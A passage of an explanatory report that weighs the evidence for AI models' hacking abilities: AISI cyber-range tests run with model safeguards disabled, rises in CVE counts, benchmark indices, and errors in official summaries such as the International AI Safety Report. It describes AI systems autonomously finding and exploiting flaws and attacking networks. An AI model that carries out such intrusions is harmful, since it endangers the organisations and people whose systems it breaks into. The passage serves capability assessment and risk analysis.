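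The range was still easier than a well-run company's network. It had automatic protection but no security staff to respond, and AISI had switched off a Windows feature that guards passwords because it didn't work well in the simulation. The systems also had no patches from September 2026 onward. A mistake in the router's settings let the models pretend to be inside the network without first breaking into its outer machines. AISI tested the models with their safeguards disabled, so a member of the public might not get the same help from them. The phrase "every completed run" also excludes any attempts that ended early.

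### Benchmarks and the rise in CVEs

A simulation can't show what happens to real software. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, looked at public vulnerability records instead. It counted the high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities (CVEs) reported by 21 notable organizations, including Microsoft, Linux and Mozilla, and left out less reputable sources. These organizations reported more than 3.5 times as many in June 2026 as in any month before the Mythos announcement.

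The timing suggests that AI caused much of the rise in the CVE count, and Epoch considers it almost certain that some of the rise happened because vulnerabilities became easier to find. But people were also searching harder. Anthropic had offered partners up to $100 million in credits for using its models, and OpenAI had its own program. That much spending on an older model might also have produced a surge. The CVE count therefore can't show how much of the increase came from Mythos being better and how much from people using AI more.

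Lbath and colleagues examined more than 300,000 CVE records and found a similar rise that is even harder to attribute. There were 2.3 times as many records in 2026 as in 2025, so the increase makes up 57% of the 2026 records. Only 2.4 to 2.8% of the 2026 records in each quarter listed an AI system as the finder. Even if all of these were part of the increase, they would explain only about 5% of it. The rest must come from uncredited AI discoveries, such as Mozilla's 271 bugs, or from other causes.

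Their other measurements make it less likely that a change in reporting habits is the whole explanation. The share of records rated high or critical rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% between July and October 2026, even when they compared the same organizations and types of flaw. Where they could date the flawed code, severe bugs at least ten years old turned up 6 to 11 times as often as in 2025. However, the records don't yet show attackers using flaws noticeably sooner after disclosure.

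Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks into an index to separate ability from spending. It put Mythos about 7 months ahead of the earlier trend (90% range 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months), so the ranges overlap. Epoch concluded that Mythos was clearly a large advance in writing exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws on a fixed budget was unclear.

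Epoch also explained part of the disagreement over Mythos. Some evaluators had tested an early version, which was close to GPT-5.5, while Project Glasswing's partners received a stronger one. AISI's table shows the same pattern, with three successes each for GPT-5.5 and the early version. Skeptics' reports of a tie were accurate for the early version but not for the one in use.

Even this outside analysis depends partly on sellers. Epoch said that much of Mythos's lead came from four sets of tests. Anthropic built one and ran the Mythos trials for another, ExploitGym. For a third, ExploitBench, Epoch had full records of the other models' runs but took Mythos's scores from the benchmark's website. The fourth was AISI's ranges. Epoch's appendix discloses most of this, but not that Anthropic ran the ExploitGym trials. Epoch also listed four false positives in curl's May scan, but curl's team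 had counted three false positives and one ordinary bug.

### How official reports use the figures

Governments read such evidence in summaries, which can introduce new errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026), a review that experts write for policymakers, describes in its summary of cyberattacks an AI agent that found 77% of the vulnerabilities in one "premier cyber competition", "placing it in the top 5% of over 400 (mostly human) teams".

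The claim combines figures from two competitions into one that never took place. The 77% comes from the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, where all seven teams used AI. The top 5% comes from "AI vs Humans", the puzzle contest that Petrov and Volkov described.

The seven systems found 77% of the planted flaws between them, as ACTION correctly reported even while promoting one of the teams. Trail of Bits, the runner-up, reported 28 vulnerabilities, or at most 44% of those planted. In October 2025, the first update to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) mistakenly credited "one AI system" with the 77%, and four months later the summary added the ranking from the other contest. DARPA's correction raised the joint result to 86%, so the figure policymakers read was too high for one system and too low for all seven together.

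DARPA sells nothing and had described the result as the teams' joint work, so vendor marketing did not cause this error. The report handled a real vendor claim better. It attributed Anthropic's "80–90%" figure to "one AI developer" and added that people had made the critical decisions. But it applied the figure to "the effort involved in an intrusion", while Anthropic's full report applied it to tactical work.

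The report also included a failure alongside a success, which vendors seldom do, and the two results together tell readers more than either one alone. One AI system finished in the top 3% of picoCTF, a high-school-level contest, but solved nothing in the professional-level PlaidCTF.

Lbath and colleagues use a stricter method, grading each result by who supports it: the developer alone (E1), the developer with details that others can check (E2), or an independent party (E3). They also rate autonomy and correctness separately. A system's autonomy level counts only if most of its results prove correct. A human check afterwards doesn't lower the level, though Mayoral-Vilches argued that any veto makes a system less than autonomous.

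The grades still depend on choices about what to count. Lbath and colleagues credit XBOW with working without human intervention from June 2025 because 72% of its closed reports were genuine, including duplicates. If they included only newly accepted reports, the figure would be 49% and XBOW's autonomy level wouldn't count. XBOW's staff also reviewed the reports before submitting them, so the 72% reflects their judgment as well as the tool's performance.

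Mythos received a higher rating, for expert-level accuracy on code that specialists had examined for years. The main evidence was that "independent firms" had confirmed 90.6% of 1,752 findings, but those firms work for Anthropic, so they are less independent than a maintainer or AISI. The review also supports the skeptics' view that Mythos was not unique. It found that by October 2025, AI agents had discovered, validated and patched real flaws without human intervention. In April 2026, the month Anthropic announced Mythos, models that anyone can download reached the same level of autonomy in finding and validating flaws.

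Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber risk* (2026) reported in June that American, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand intelligence officials expected AI to supercharge hacking. Their agencies don't sell AI models, but they share information with each other, so analysts shouldn't count the joint warning as five independent tests.

### Mistakes in both directions

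Believers and skeptics have both made statements that later evidence weakened.

| Date | Statement | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI-enabled groups carried out 80% of ransomware attacks | MIT withdrew the paper in October 2025 |
| June 2025 | XBOW outperformed every human participant on HackerOne's US board | It led in points, helped by many reports to unpaid programs |
| October 2025 | One AI system found 77% of DARPA's planted flaws | Seven systems found them together |
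| February 2026 | AI systems cannot yet carry out cyberattacks autonomously | Mythos completed a simulated attack in April, and OpenAI's agents attacked real companies in July |
| April 2026 | There is no flood of critical CVEs, so there is no evidence for Mythos's abilities | By June, severe CVEs had passed 3.5 times their earlier record |

The inflated statements were wrong when people made them, and anyone who read the sources closely could have seen that. The February statement, from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, may have been accurate at the time because it included the word "yet". Relying on it became a mistake only after the summer. The same report listed breaking encryption among the tasks that needed abilities AI lacked. By July, Anthropic had published an attack, found with Claude, on a proposed digital signature scheme. Skeptical statements about AI therefore need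 a date as much as vendors' claims do.

A reader of Schneier's blog made the April statement ten days after Anthropic's announcement. Almost all of the flaws were still under embargo, so few CVEs would have appeared whether Mythos was excellent or useless. The likelihood ratio was therefore close to 1, and the missing CVEs should have changed the reader's opinion as little as a boast that nobody can check.

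The right amount of doubt also depends on the decision. A company choosing between two hacking tools may waste money if it trusts the claims too much, while a hospital deciding how quickly to install security updates may suffer a break-in if it doubts them too much. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC urged organizations to revisit their risk assessments. Even a hospital that distrusts every AI developer could follow AISI's April advice to install updates regularly, control access and keep thorough logs, since those measures also work against human hackers.
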